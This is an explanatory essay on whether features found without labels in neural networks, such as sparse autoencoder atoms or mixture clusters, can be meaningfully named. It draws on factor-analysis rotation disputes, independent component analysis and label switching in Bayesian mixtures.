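# Naming features found without labels in neural networks: what identifiability allows

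## What must be settled before a feature can be named

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, turn each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute their output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, search the activations for patterns: a cluster of inputs that the network treats alike, a direction along which the activations vary, or a component that is active on a few inputs and near zero on the rest. Many of the methods search without instructions about what to find. A pattern found this way is called a feature, and the software identifies it only by an arbitrary number, such as component 1. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which the feature is strong and gives it a name, perhaps "plural nouns" or "honesty".

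A feature's name is a claim about the network, and people act on it. They monitor an "honesty" feature for signs of lying, or amplify it in the hope of making the model more truthful. Statisticians have long asked whether data can support such claims. They would call a feature a latent variable, meaning a quantity that can't be observed and has to be inferred. Psychologists faced the same question early in the twentieth century when they tried to name the abilities behind test scores, and the mathematics that came out of their disputes applies to neural networks with few changes. Its central concept is identifiability, which is roughly whether the data and the stated assumptions leave one answer or many.

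### Directions, dictionaries and steering

Most methods for finding features start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations are sums of concept directions, each weighted by how present its concept is. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on images in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave a vision network one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The activations for the first two images added up to approximately the activations for the third. In ten further examples, the match beat a calibrated baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while sums of raw pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). Subtracting the activations for "ball" from those for "pink ball" left a direction that they call "pink", and adding it to "elephant" gave roughly the activations for a pink elephant. Ten examples are weak evidence for a hypothesis about concepts in general, but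 "pink" is a typical named direction.

A network usually has fewer activations than there are concepts worth representing, so the concept directions cannot all stand at right angles and each activation mixes several of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for taking the mixture apart. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

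z = f(x),  x̂ = Dz + b

where x is an activation vector with N entries and x̂ is its reconstruction. The columns of D are K directions, with K much larger than N. Together they make up the dictionary, and each one is an atom. The vector z is the sparse code: all but k of its K entries are zero. In the popular TopK version the encoder f subtracts the offset b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts all the parts to shrink the squared error between x and x̂.

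Suppose a toy SAE has three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with k = 1 and no offset, and its encoder's matrix holds the same atoms. For the activation vector (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only the largest, 5, and rebuilds the vector exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). (With k = 2, 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) would also rebuild it exactly, so sparse codes are unique only under further conditions.) To name the atom (0.6, 0.8), someone would then collect the inputs on which it is active and try to describe what they share. Klindt and colleagues recount an early case from 2021, in which Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, to the language model BERT and named some of what they found "repetitive pattern detectors".

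A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It can be an atom from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a difference between average activations. For example, subtracting a chat model's average activations over dishonest answers from its average over honest ones gives a direction that might be named "honesty". *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) breaks such an intervention into three steps: translating the activations into concepts, changing a concept, and translating back. Two SAEs with different dictionaries translate differently, so raising the same concept changes the network in two different ways. In practice, SAEs of the same kind trained on the same data can yield very different concepts when they start from different random seeds.

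### What data can determine

Breckler (1990), in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, introduces identifiability by comparing x + 3 = 5, which has one solution, with a + b = 5, which has infinitely many. Breckler also warns that software often prints plausible estimates even for quantities that the data do not determine.

For statistical models the definition is stricter. A model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the model identifiable when

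P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is identifiable if no two different settings of its parameters would produce exactly the same distribution of data. A simulated coin can fail this test. Suppose a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. Heads comes up 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2, because only the ratio μ/σ affects the tosses. A million more tosses would not reveal μ. Neither would a better algorithm, because identifiability is a property of the model and not of the method that fits it.

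Taken literally, the definition asks too much of features. Nobody minds if component 1 and component 2 trade places. The usual remedy is to state a group G of harmless changes and to require only that

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₂ = g(θ₁) for some change g in G.

G must be a group, which means that undoing a permitted change, or making two in a row, also gives a permitted change. Otherwise, "the same up to G" would not be an equivalence relation. Solutions that cannot be distinguished using the data and assumptions form an equivalence class, and proving identifiability up to G means proving that solutions in the same class differ only by changes in G. Squires and Ravikumar define identifiability relative to the set of models one admits and the changes one permits, so the statement "SAE features are identifiable" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

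| Change left open | Example with features a and b | Consequence for a name |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | a and b swap places | None, if the name follows the feature and not its label |
| Sign | a becomes −a | "Honesty" may come out as "dishonesty" |
| Scale | a becomes 3a | The name stands, but amounts have no absolute unit |
| Invertible map of each feature alone | a becomes a³ | The name stands, but equal steps no longer mean equal amounts |
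| Invertible map within a block | a and b mix with each other, but with nothing else | Only the block can carry a name |
| Rotation | a and b become (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2 | No single feature can carry a name |
| General invertible map | a becomes a + 2b, or any other mixture that one can undo | As for rotation, and the angles between features also lose their meaning |

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning (2026)* treats recovery up to permutation and separate maps of each variable as the most interpretable case, and recovery by blocks as a weaker result that can still be useful. In mixture models, permutation is called label switching and has its own literature. Rotation makes naming hardest, as an example with two school tests can show.

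### Two names for the same scores

Suppose that a verbal ability v and a numerical ability n are independent, and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two tests draw on both abilities. Leaving out measurement error,

reading = 0.8v + 0.4n
arithmetic = 0.4v + 0.8n.

Now define g = (v + n)/√2 and t = (v − n)/√2. These are standard Gaussian variables too. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. In terms of g and t, the same scores are

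reading = 0.85g + 0.28t
arithmetic = 0.85g − 0.28t.

One analyst's software returns v, which affects mostly reading, and n, which affects mostly arithmetic, so the analyst names them "verbal" and "numerical". A second analyst's software returns g, which raises both scores equally, and t, which raises reading and lowers arithmetic. This analyst names them "general ability" and "verbal tilt". A student with v = 2 and n = 0 scores 1.6 in reading and 0.8 in arithmetic. In the second analyst's model, the same student has g = t = 1.41, which gives the same scores.

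No sample of students can provide evidence for one analyst's description over the other's. If we put the loadings (the coefficients 0.8 and 0.4) into a matrix G with a row for each test, the covariance matrix of the scores is GGᵀ. The loadings on v and n give each test a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and the covariance is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. The loadings on g and t, before rounding, give the same variance, 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, and the same covariance, 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. Mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two descriptions predict the same distribution of scores.

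In general, if R is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, perhaps with a flip of an axis, so that RᵀR is the identity), then Gs = (GRᵀ)(Rs), and the new loadings GRᵀ give the same covariance, GRᵀRGᵀ = GGᵀ. This holds for every angle, so the pairs v, n and g, t are two members of a continuous family of solutions. The data give only two variances and one covariance to determine four loadings, which leaves the angle undetermined.

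Some software still returns the same pair every time. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance first, gives g and t here and assigns 90% of the variance to g. This choice is a convention of PCA, and the output would be the same even if v and n each had their own brain region.

### The quarrel over rotation

Psychologists disagreed about a larger version of this example. Charles Spearman held that one general factor, which he too called g, runs through all the activities considered intelligent. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, agreed that mental tests correlate positively and that an analyst can therefore always make one factor conspicuous. But he argued that this factor changes with the set of tests, and that choosing one ability as the axis of reference is "statistically arbitrary", since verbal or arithmetical ability would serve equally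 well. There might be psychological reasons for Spearman's choice, but the correlations alone did not justify it.

Thurstone met the same problem. He had 1,300 raters each think of a person they knew well and underline the adjectives that fitted from a list of sixty. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives. He pictured the adjectives as points on a sphere, closer together the more strongly they correlated. The data fix the points and the number of dimensions, but the axes can point in any direction. So he looked for clusters of points instead of naming the five axes. Friendly, congenial, broad-minded, generous and cheerful lay close together whichever way the axes pointed.

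That was a good answer to rotation, but the clusters still depend on which adjectives are on the list. "Religious" stood apart from the other words because the list contained no other word for piety, and Thurstone wanted to repeat such studies until several adjectives covered every important trait. Even a robust factor can be hard to name. One factor dominated a set of attitude scales that about 380 students had filled in. Thurstone called it radicalism, with conservatism at the opposite end, but conceded that it might be nearly the same thing as religion, because the most pious people were also likely to oppose evolutionary doctrines, birth control and easy divorce.

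Later writers warn of the naming fallacy. Breckler, who calls it the nominalistic fallacy, writes that inventing a latent variable to explain a pattern of correlations does not guarantee that the variable exists, or that anyone understands it. The teaching text *Latent Variables* illustrates the problem with five indicators for twelve census tracts in Los Angeles. The first principal component loads positively on all five, from 0.58 for population to 0.93 for the professional indicator, and looks like socioeconomic status, but it could also be an effect of population alone. Factor analysis of the same indicators, with a rotation that lets the factors correlate, puts schooling, house value and the professional indicator on one factor (loadings of 0.76 to 1.00) and population and employment on another (1.01 and 0.97). These two factors suggest the names "wealth" and "size" instead of "socioeconomic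 status". Twelve tracts reveal little about Los Angeles, but the example shows that the natural names can change with the method of analysis even when the data stay the same. VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, similarly objects that researchers often read each factor as a single real variable with causal effects, which their analyses have not established.

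The textbook chapter *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* compares factor analysts' two standard ways of handling this. Exploratory analysis lets every factor affect every test and then rotates the solution. Confirmatory analysis adds constraints from knowledge of the subject until the parameters are identifiable. Rotating until the factors are easy to read makes them easier to name, but that isn't evidence that they are correct. Constraints that make the parameters identifiable give a unique answer even if they are wrong. In the example of the two school tests, assuming that reading draws on only one factor fixes the angle, but that factor is 0.89v + 0.45n, which is neither "verbal" nor "general ability".

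Even when the axes are fixed, measurement error leaves a factor's values partly undetermined. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) considers a single factor behind four tests, with known loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The tests account for only about 74% of the factor's variance. The other 26% can come from any variable that does not correlate with the tests, as the mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed in 1928. Two versions of the factor with equal and opposite remainders correlate at 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and both fit the model perfectly. One can therefore know exactly how the factor relates to each test and still not know which student has more of it. A feature in a network similarly has a direction and a rule for when it is active. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary of directions does not guarantee stable sparse codes,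 which record how active each feature is.

### How non-Gaussian sources fix the axes

The trouble with v and n arose because two independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Suppose instead that v and n are uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which keeps their variance at 1. The cloud is now a square with its sides along v and n, while g and t run along its diagonals and are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. A student with the highest possible g, 2.45, must have the maximum of both abilities and therefore t = 0, whereas a student with g = 0 can have any t from −2.45 to 2.45. With enough scores, an analyst can detect this dependence and rule out g and t as independent sources.

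Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is based on this observation. Its model is x = As, where A is an invertible square matrix and the sources s are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. ICA finds the sources by searching for the combinations of the data that look least Gaussian, because, by the central limit theorem, mixtures of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for the uniform v and −0.6 for g, so the search moves away from g and towards v or n.

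Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, for sources with smooth densities, that no rival solution survives. (An older theorem by Darmois and Skitovich is more general, and covers the uniform case.) It goes like this:

- Standardise the data so that all variances are 1 and all covariances 0. Any two solutions s and y then differ only by an orthogonal matrix, y = As.
- If the components of y are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each. All its mixed second derivatives are therefore zero, and its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal.
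- Computed from the sources, that same matrix is ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal and its entries are the curvatures of the sources' log-densities. So ADAᵀ has to be diagonal at every point.
- The curvature is constant for a Gaussian and varies for everything else. With at most one Gaussian source there is a point at which all the entries of D differ.
- A symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all differ has only one set of eigenvectors, apart from order and sign. So A can do nothing except reorder the sources and flip their signs.

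The proof fails with two Gaussian sources because it requires a point where their curvatures differ, and their curvatures are equal everywhere. The two source directions can still be rotated freely within the plane they span.

The order, sign and scale of the components remain undetermined. Squires and Ravikumar fix the scale by setting every variance to 1 and list relabelling as the only remaining ambiguity, but the sign is also ambiguous, since −v has the same variance as v and is just as far from Gaussian. For steering, the sign is the main concern, because a component named "honesty" in one run may point towards lying in the next.

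The ICA theorem assumes that the sources are independent, which is a strong assumption. Thurstone took it as fact that mental abilities correlate positively, so the theorem would not cover his case. Concepts in text and images are correlated too (flamingos are mostly pink), and when the sources are dependent, the theorem guarantees nothing about what ICA returns. The theorem also requires linear mixing, because independence does not determine the sources under arbitrary nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning, the classical problem that SAEs address, is close to ICA with noise and with more components than dimensions. Finding features with an SAE is therefore a harder version of the factor analysts' problem.

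### Coming back, matching, and singling out

A feature's name can fail for three reasons, and each requires a different kind of evidence. The feature may not reappear when someone repeats the analysis. It may reappear but not match the concept. Or it may match the concept well enough, but the name fits other features, or other interpretations of the same feature, equally well.

Stability is the agreement between solutions from repeated runs, which shows whether a feature comes back. Researchers can measure it on any network by training again with a new seed and comparing the solutions, even if they don't know the true latent variables. Recovery is the agreement between a solution and the true latent variables, so they can measure it only where those variables are known, as in synthetic data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning (2026)* draws the same distinction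 in theory between statistical identifiability, which makes representations consistent, and structural identifiability, which makes them consistently "correct".

A method that reliably recovers the true directions must also be stable across runs. If two runs each land within a distance ε of the true directions, after reordering and sign flips, they lie within 2ε of each other. So if two runs differ by more than 2ε, at least one is more than ε from the truth, but the comparison doesn't show which. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for any claim to have found a network's real concepts.

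However, a method can be stable without finding the features that produced the data. Given enough students, PCA on the uniform test scores returns nearly the same axes, g and t, on every new sample, but v and n produced the scores, and ICA on the same data would have found them. PCA is stable because its rule for choosing axes does not change. An SAE could be stable for the same sort of reason, if its architecture or sparsity penalty favours certain directions whatever the network is doing.

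To measure recovery, one must decide which differences between the found and true features to ignore. A common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each found feature with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations. It is 0.71 when g and t are compared with v and n. A linear regression that predicts v and n from g and t fits perfectly, scoring 1.00. The correlation score ignores only order, sign and scale, but the regression score ignores any invertible linear map, even one that mixes features, so a high regression score cannot justify naming a single feature. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that each such score depends on assumptions of this kind, and reports that every score it examined fails in at least one common setting.

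Another objection to recovery is philosophical, that a trained network may contain no list of true variables to recover. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that work on identifiability often presupposes one privileged description of the world, and proposes a more modest reading. Two representations count as equivalent if no observation or intervention available to us can distinguish them, and identifiability describes the structure they share. On this view, "honesty" need not refer to a hidden entity, but it must make a difference to something we can observe or do. Neither "verbal" nor "general ability" made such a difference with Gaussian scores.

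Retraining a network cannot show whether a name singles out the feature it describes. Psychologists use the term jingle-jangle fallacy for giving different things the same name (a jingle) or the same thing different names (a jangle). *What are we really measuring?* traces part of the problem to questionnaires, where items can fall under one factor because they are worded alike, not because they tap the same mental process. Similar problems arise with networks. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the "repetitive pattern detectors" in BERT may be akin to what other researchers later named induction heads, which would make the two names a jangle. And a feature that is active on honest answers may respond to a plain, unhurried style that those answers happen to share. To decide between conservatism and religion, Thurstone would have needed students who had one without the other, such as devout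 radicals or nonreligious conservatives. Labeling a feature "honesty" likewise requires inputs that separate honesty from style, such as plainly worded lies and ornate truths.

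## Mixture components: matching labels across draws and runs

Swapping the labels of two features is the mildest change that data can leave open, because the features themselves stay the same. It still causes trouble when an analyst combines several solutions, since component 1 in one solution may be component 2 in the next. Statisticians know the problem best from finite mixtures, the standard probabilistic models of clusters. A mixture of K components has the density

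p(x) = w₁ f(x | θ₁) + … + w_K f(x | θ_K),

where f is a family of distributions, such as the Gaussians, θ_k stands for the parameters of component k, and the weights w_k are positive and sum to 1. Each observation belongs to component k with probability w_k and then follows that component's distribution. If the observations are activation vectors, each component is a cluster of inputs that a name might describe.

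### Why the components look identical

A mixture's density is a weighted sum of its K components, so all K! ways of numbering them give the same likelihood. Someone who wants only the best-fitting parameters can pick any of the K! equal maxima. A Bayesian analysis, however, averages over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If the prior treats the components alike, as it usually does, the posterior is the same under every numbering, so every component has the same marginal posterior.

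In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to measurements of 1,000 crabs. Karl Pearson had analysed the same data in 1894, when a colleague suspected two new subspecies. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens then shuffled the component labels, as the model's symmetry permits. Averaged over the draws, both components had the same mean, and each crab had a probability of about 1/2 of belonging to component 1, although the posterior clearly had two peaks.

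In practice, analysts explore the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves from one parameter setting to another and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Whenever it crosses from one copy of the posterior to another, the labels switch. Suppose that a run with two components returns three draws of their means:

(0.1, 3.9), (4.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 4.0).

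Every draw has one cluster near 0 and one near 4, but the averages are 1.37 for component 1 and 2.60 for component 2, where there is no cluster. If we swap the labels in the second draw, making it (−0.1, 4.1), the averages become −0.03 and 4.00. In a long run where the labels switch freely, both raw averages would approach 2. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warns that posterior means often give "nonsensical answers" because of label switching.

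Separate runs raise the same problem, even without Bayesian statistics. If someone clusters a network's activations twice with different seeds, the plural nouns may end up in component 3 the first time and component 17 the second. An analyst can treat each run as a draw and match the labels using the same methods.

### Lining up the labels

The oldest remedy is to sort the components in every draw, for instance by their means. Sorting by mean works for the three draws above, but sorting by weight can fail. Suppose the cluster near 0 has weight 0.48 in the first draw, 0.51 in the second and 0.49 in the third. Sorting by weight, smallest first, would then make the cluster near 4 component 1 in the second draw only, and the averages would again be 1.37 and 2.60. Young (2008), in *An Overview of Mixture Models*, warns of this bias when two weights are both close to one half.

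Sorting by means can fail too. Jasra and colleagues fitted six Gaussians to the velocities of 82 galaxies, in thousands of kilometres per second, and compared sorting with the relabelling algorithm that Stephens proposed:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mean after sorting | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
| Average mean after Stephens's relabelling | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

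Both rows add up to 127.1, because relabelling only moves values from one component to another. By Stephens's method, components 4 and 5 have nearly the same mean, so either can have the lower mean in a given draw. Sorting always labels the lower one component 4, which mixes the two up and makes their averages differ more. Formally, a sorting rule replaces the prior with one that is K! times the old prior where the order holds and zero elsewhere, so it can influence the results more than the analyst intended.

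Sorting components by one measurement is still reasonable when that measurement separates them well. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) orders two groups by the first coordinate of their means, which separated them in the trial's data. But activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and Jasra and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a suitable constraint in multivariate problems.

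Stephens's algorithm compares how the draws classify the observations. For each draw, one computes the probability p_ik that observation i belongs to component k, which is component k's share of the density at that observation. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, a guide to a software package of the same name, sets out the steps:

1. Start with some labelling of every draw, usually the one the sampler produced.
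2. Average the classification probabilities over all draws to get q_ik.
3. For each draw, choose the permutation of its labels that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these averages, Σ p_ik log(p_ik / q_ik), summed over observations and components.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

In the example with three draws, suppose a single observation near 0 has probabilities (0.99, 0.01) of belonging to components 1 and 2 in the first and third draws, and (0.01, 0.99) in the second. The averages across draws are (0.66, 0.34). The second draw's divergence from these averages is 1.03 with its current labels and 0.36 with them swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. The averages then become (0.99, 0.01), all divergences are zero, and the algorithm stops.

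Papastamoulis rates the method as very efficient at finding the correct relabelling, but it must store a probability for every combination of draw, observation and component. For 10,000 draws, a million activation vectors and 100 clusters, that is 10¹² numbers. The algorithm can also settle on a locally best solution, so it is worth starting it from several labellings. The objection to sorting also applies to this method. On the crab data it ended up ordering the components by their means, and Jasra and colleagues regard it as an automatic way to choose an ordering constraint.

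Matching draws to a reference allocation requires less storage. An allocation lists the component to which each observation belongs. The analyst chooses one allocation as the reference, often from the draw with the highest posterior probability, and permutes the labels of every other draw to agree with it on as many observations as possible. For example, if the reference is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and a draw is 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, they agree on one observation before the draw's labels are swapped and on four after. With 20 components there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, too many to try, but standard algorithms for the assignment problem find the best match without trying them all. *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model* (2026), for example, uses this method.

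Matching draws to a reference can fail when the posterior contains two different explanations of the data, such as a wide cluster around a narrow one and two clusters side by side. Labels from a reference based on one explanation may not fit any component in draws from the other. Overlapping clusters cause a milder version of this problem. *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (Zhu and Fan, 2018) compares six relabelling methods on simulated mixtures, including one with components centred at −20, 20 and 21. The methods agreed on the isolated component and differed most where components lay close together.

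In *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015), Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues use a few observations as anchors. They look for one observation per group such that no two ever share a component. Component 1 is then whichever component contains the first anchor, component 2 whichever contains the second, and so on. This takes little computation and resembles how people identify a cluster as "the one with *cats* in it". It fails when the number of groups in a draw differs from the number of anchors, or when two anchors fall into the same group. Egidi and colleagues delete such draws. The remaining draws are a sample from the posterior conditional on there being as many groups as anchors and each anchor being in a different group, so the deletion removes the draws that are evidence against the clustering.

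An analyst can also avoid matching and report only quantities that don't depend on the labels. In the three draws, the distance between the two means is 3.8, 4.2 and 4.1, and the average is 4.03 however we number the components. Predictions for new data don't depend on the labels either, nor does the probability that two given observations share a component. The analyst can use these pairwise probabilities to build a single clustering that disagrees as little as possible with the draws. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends letting the labels switch freely and building such a consensus afterwards. The approach respects the symmetry of the model, but it can't be used to estimate the size of a particular component or the uncertainty in its mean. Jasra and colleagues prefer this approach when the analyst wants only one result, such as a clustering,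 and prefer relabelling when many results depend on labels.

### Switching as a check on the sampler

Label switching can show whether a sampler has explored the whole posterior, because the posterior is known in advance to have K! equal copies and a full exploration would visit all of them. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 observations from four well-separated Gaussians centred at −3, 0, 3 and 6. They ran a Gibbs sampler, a common form of MCMC that alternates between assigning observations to components and updating the components, for 150,000 iterations. The sampler visited only one of the 24 copies, although its output looked excellent, with four steady means in the right places. A tempering sampler, which temporarily flattens the posterior to cross between peaks, visited 22.

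Other statisticians have replied that the copies are redundant, so nothing is lost by staying in one. Permuting the labels at random after each step would force the sampler to visit every copy, but those visits would then no longer be a useful check. A sampler that cannot move between copies on its own may also be unable to reach a different explanation of the data, and random permutations only hide this. *Folded Transport MCMC (2026)* objects to relabelling on similar grounds, because relabelling tidies the output without ensuring that the sampler explored the posterior adequately. It proposes sampling from a single copy from the start.

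van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, go as far as to call label switching "proof of adequate mixing". That is too strong. A sampler can move freely among the copies of one explanation and never find another, so switching is at most a necessary condition. Likewise, ten clusterings of a network's activations can agree and all miss the same alternative.

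### Different components, same data

The rival solutions so far have differed only in how they number the states, but Squires and Ravikumar give a small example in which the states themselves differ. A hidden state is a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. State a emits the symbol u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while state b always emits v. So u appears with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and v with probability 1/2. Two equally likely states, c and d, would give the same data if c always emitted u and d always emitted v.

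No relabelling turns one model into the other. After seeing v, the states a and b are equally likely under the first model, because v from a makes up 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of all symbols and v from b makes up another 1/4. Under the second model, the state is certainly d. Some of the variation in the first model comes from unreliable emission, while all of it in the second comes from the hidden states. Squires and Ravikumar show that one can convert the first model into the second by replacing a with c two thirds of the time and with d otherwise, and always replacing b with d, but that no such conversion works in reverse.

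Their general framework describes a model by a distribution Q over hidden concepts and a mixing rule M, which gives the probability of each observation for each concept. The data determine only the combination of the two. To limit how many pairs of Q and M can fit the same data, the framework requires every admissible mixing rule to work in two stages. A one-to-one map first sends each concept to its own parameters, such as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. A second rule, the same for all models, then turns parameters into observations, and different distributions of parameters must produce different distributions of data.

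Under this condition and some technical ones, two models that fit equally well can differ only by a one-to-one map of the concepts. The map must turn Q into another admissible distribution, and another admissible mixing rule must be able to compensate for it. If all the maps that meet both requirements belong to a group G, the model is identifiable up to G. In a mixture, the concepts are the numbers 1 to K, so the candidate maps are the K! permutations. In linear ICA, the candidates are the invertible linear maps.

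The two-state example violates the requirement on the fixed rule. Its parameter is the probability of emitting u, and every distribution of that probability with mean 1/2 gives the same stream of symbols. Gaussians meet the requirement, as Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968.

### Which mixtures are identifiable

For mixtures, identifiability up to permutation means that the data also determine the number of components. The definition excludes components with zero weight and components with identical parameters. The criterion is linear independence, meaning that no distribution in the family equals a weighted sum of finitely many others, even with negative weights. Uniform distributions fail this criterion because an even mixture of the uniform distributions on 0 to 1 and on 1 to 2 is the uniform distribution on 0 to 2. Two analysts could therefore describe the same data correctly with different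 numbers of clusters, one or two.

| Components | Identifiable up to permutation? |
|---|---|
| Gaussians | Yes |
| Uniform distributions on intervals | No |
| One yes/no variable | No |
| Several yes/no variables, independent within each component | Not always, but almost always if there are enough variables |
| Two variables of any kind, independent within each component | No |
| Three or more variables of any kind, independent within each component | Yes, if K is known and, for each variable, the components' distributions are linearly independent |

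Mixtures of several yes/no variables were long a puzzle. Teicher proved in the 1960s that mixtures of independent variables are identifiable exactly when the mixtures of each single variable are, which rules them out. Yet researchers had used them for decades, for instance to classify bacteria, with no obvious trouble. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, resolved the contradiction. They proved that, with K known, the parameters are generically identifiable from

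p ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

yes/no variables, where the brackets mean rounding up. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters chosen at random would avoid them with probability 1. Nine variables are enough for 10 components, and 21 for 1,000.

The two-state example shows why additional variables help. Suppose each hidden state now emits several symbols independently. The pair uu has probability 3/4 × (2/3)² = 1/3 in the model with a and b but 1/2 in the model with c and d, so pairs distinguish the two. However, a third model, with two equally likely states that emit u 79% and 21% of the time, gives every pair the same probability as the model with a and b. Triples distinguish these two models, because uuu has probability 0.22 in the model with a and b and 0.25 in the third model.

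The proof uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three variables. For each variable, let I be the largest number such that any I of the components have linearly independent distributions. The parameters are identifiable up to permutation if the three values of I add up to at least 2K + 2. Allman and colleagues apply this to more variables by grouping them into three blocks. A block of ⌈log₂ K⌉ yes/no variables has at least K joint outcomes, which generically gives I = K. Two such blocks and one leftover variable, with I = 2, give K + K + 2, the required minimum.

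Counting parameters cannot replace such a proof. A model with three components and four yes/no variables has 14 free parameters, fewer than the 15 free probabilities in the table of outcomes. But the tables the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit each typical one. Adding a fifth yes/no variable removes this problem.

These theorems assume that the variables are independent within each component, which few people would expect of a network's activations. They also assume that the number of components is known, but an analyst doesn't know in advance how many clusters a network has.

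### Too many components

If a mixture has more components than it needs, the extra ones can be empty or can duplicate others. Two identical components with weights 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3 and 0.3, fit the data as well as one component with weight 0.6, so there is a continuum of equally good solutions and not just the K! relabelings of one solution. Which solution appears depends on the prior. Rousseau and Mengersen, whose theorem van Havre and colleagues build on, considered the usual prior for the weights, a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α. If each component has d parameters of its own, then with enough data the extra components tend to empty when α is below d/2 and to merge with others when α is above it. For Gaussians in one dimension, d is 2 and the threshold is 1. Two near-identical clusters may therefore result from the choice of α, in which case giving them different names would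 reflect the prior and not a distinction in the data.

van Havre and colleagues exploit the theorem by fitting too many components on purpose, with a very small α, and counting those that still contain observations. Failed relabelling can also reveal superfluous components. According to *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024), if no unique labelling emerges when one clusters the draws, this suggests that the model has too many components.

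Other parts of the prior affect the count too. Jasra and colleagues reanalysed the 82 galaxies with an unknown number of components and varied only how tightly the prior held the component means together. The most probable number of components rose from 6 to 30, the maximum they allowed.

More data would help if the components had the assumed shape, but they rarely do. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that under even the slightest misspecification, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow. For example, a hundred observations from a single skewed cluster may be compatible with one Gaussian, but ten thousand reveal the skew, and the model adds a second Gaussian to fit it. A million reveal finer discrepancies, which require still more components. The theorem describes a limit, so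 it doesn't predict how many spurious components a given dataset will produce. Still, collecting more activations can't settle the number of clusters in a network.

A true number of components may still exist. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of an electrode that records several neurons at once. The number of neurons is definite, but the estimate can be wrong because usually nobody knows the exact shape of each neuron's signals.

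A common response is to fit many Gaussians and then merge those that belong together. Grün (2018), in *Model-based Clustering*, lists several criteria for merging, including how close the means are, whether the merged cluster has a single peak, and how often the components would misclassify each other's observations. But the likelihood can't be used to choose between groupings, because regrouping components does not change the overall density. For example, three Gaussians can form two clusters in three ways, all with the same fit. Grün accepts the view of the statisticians Hennig and Liao that a dataset has no unique "true" clusters until the user defines what a cluster is. In a network, "plural nouns" might therefore be one cluster or three, depending on the cluster shape the analyst allows, and giving three clusters separate names would suggest distinctions that the network may not make.

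### What a consistent label is worth

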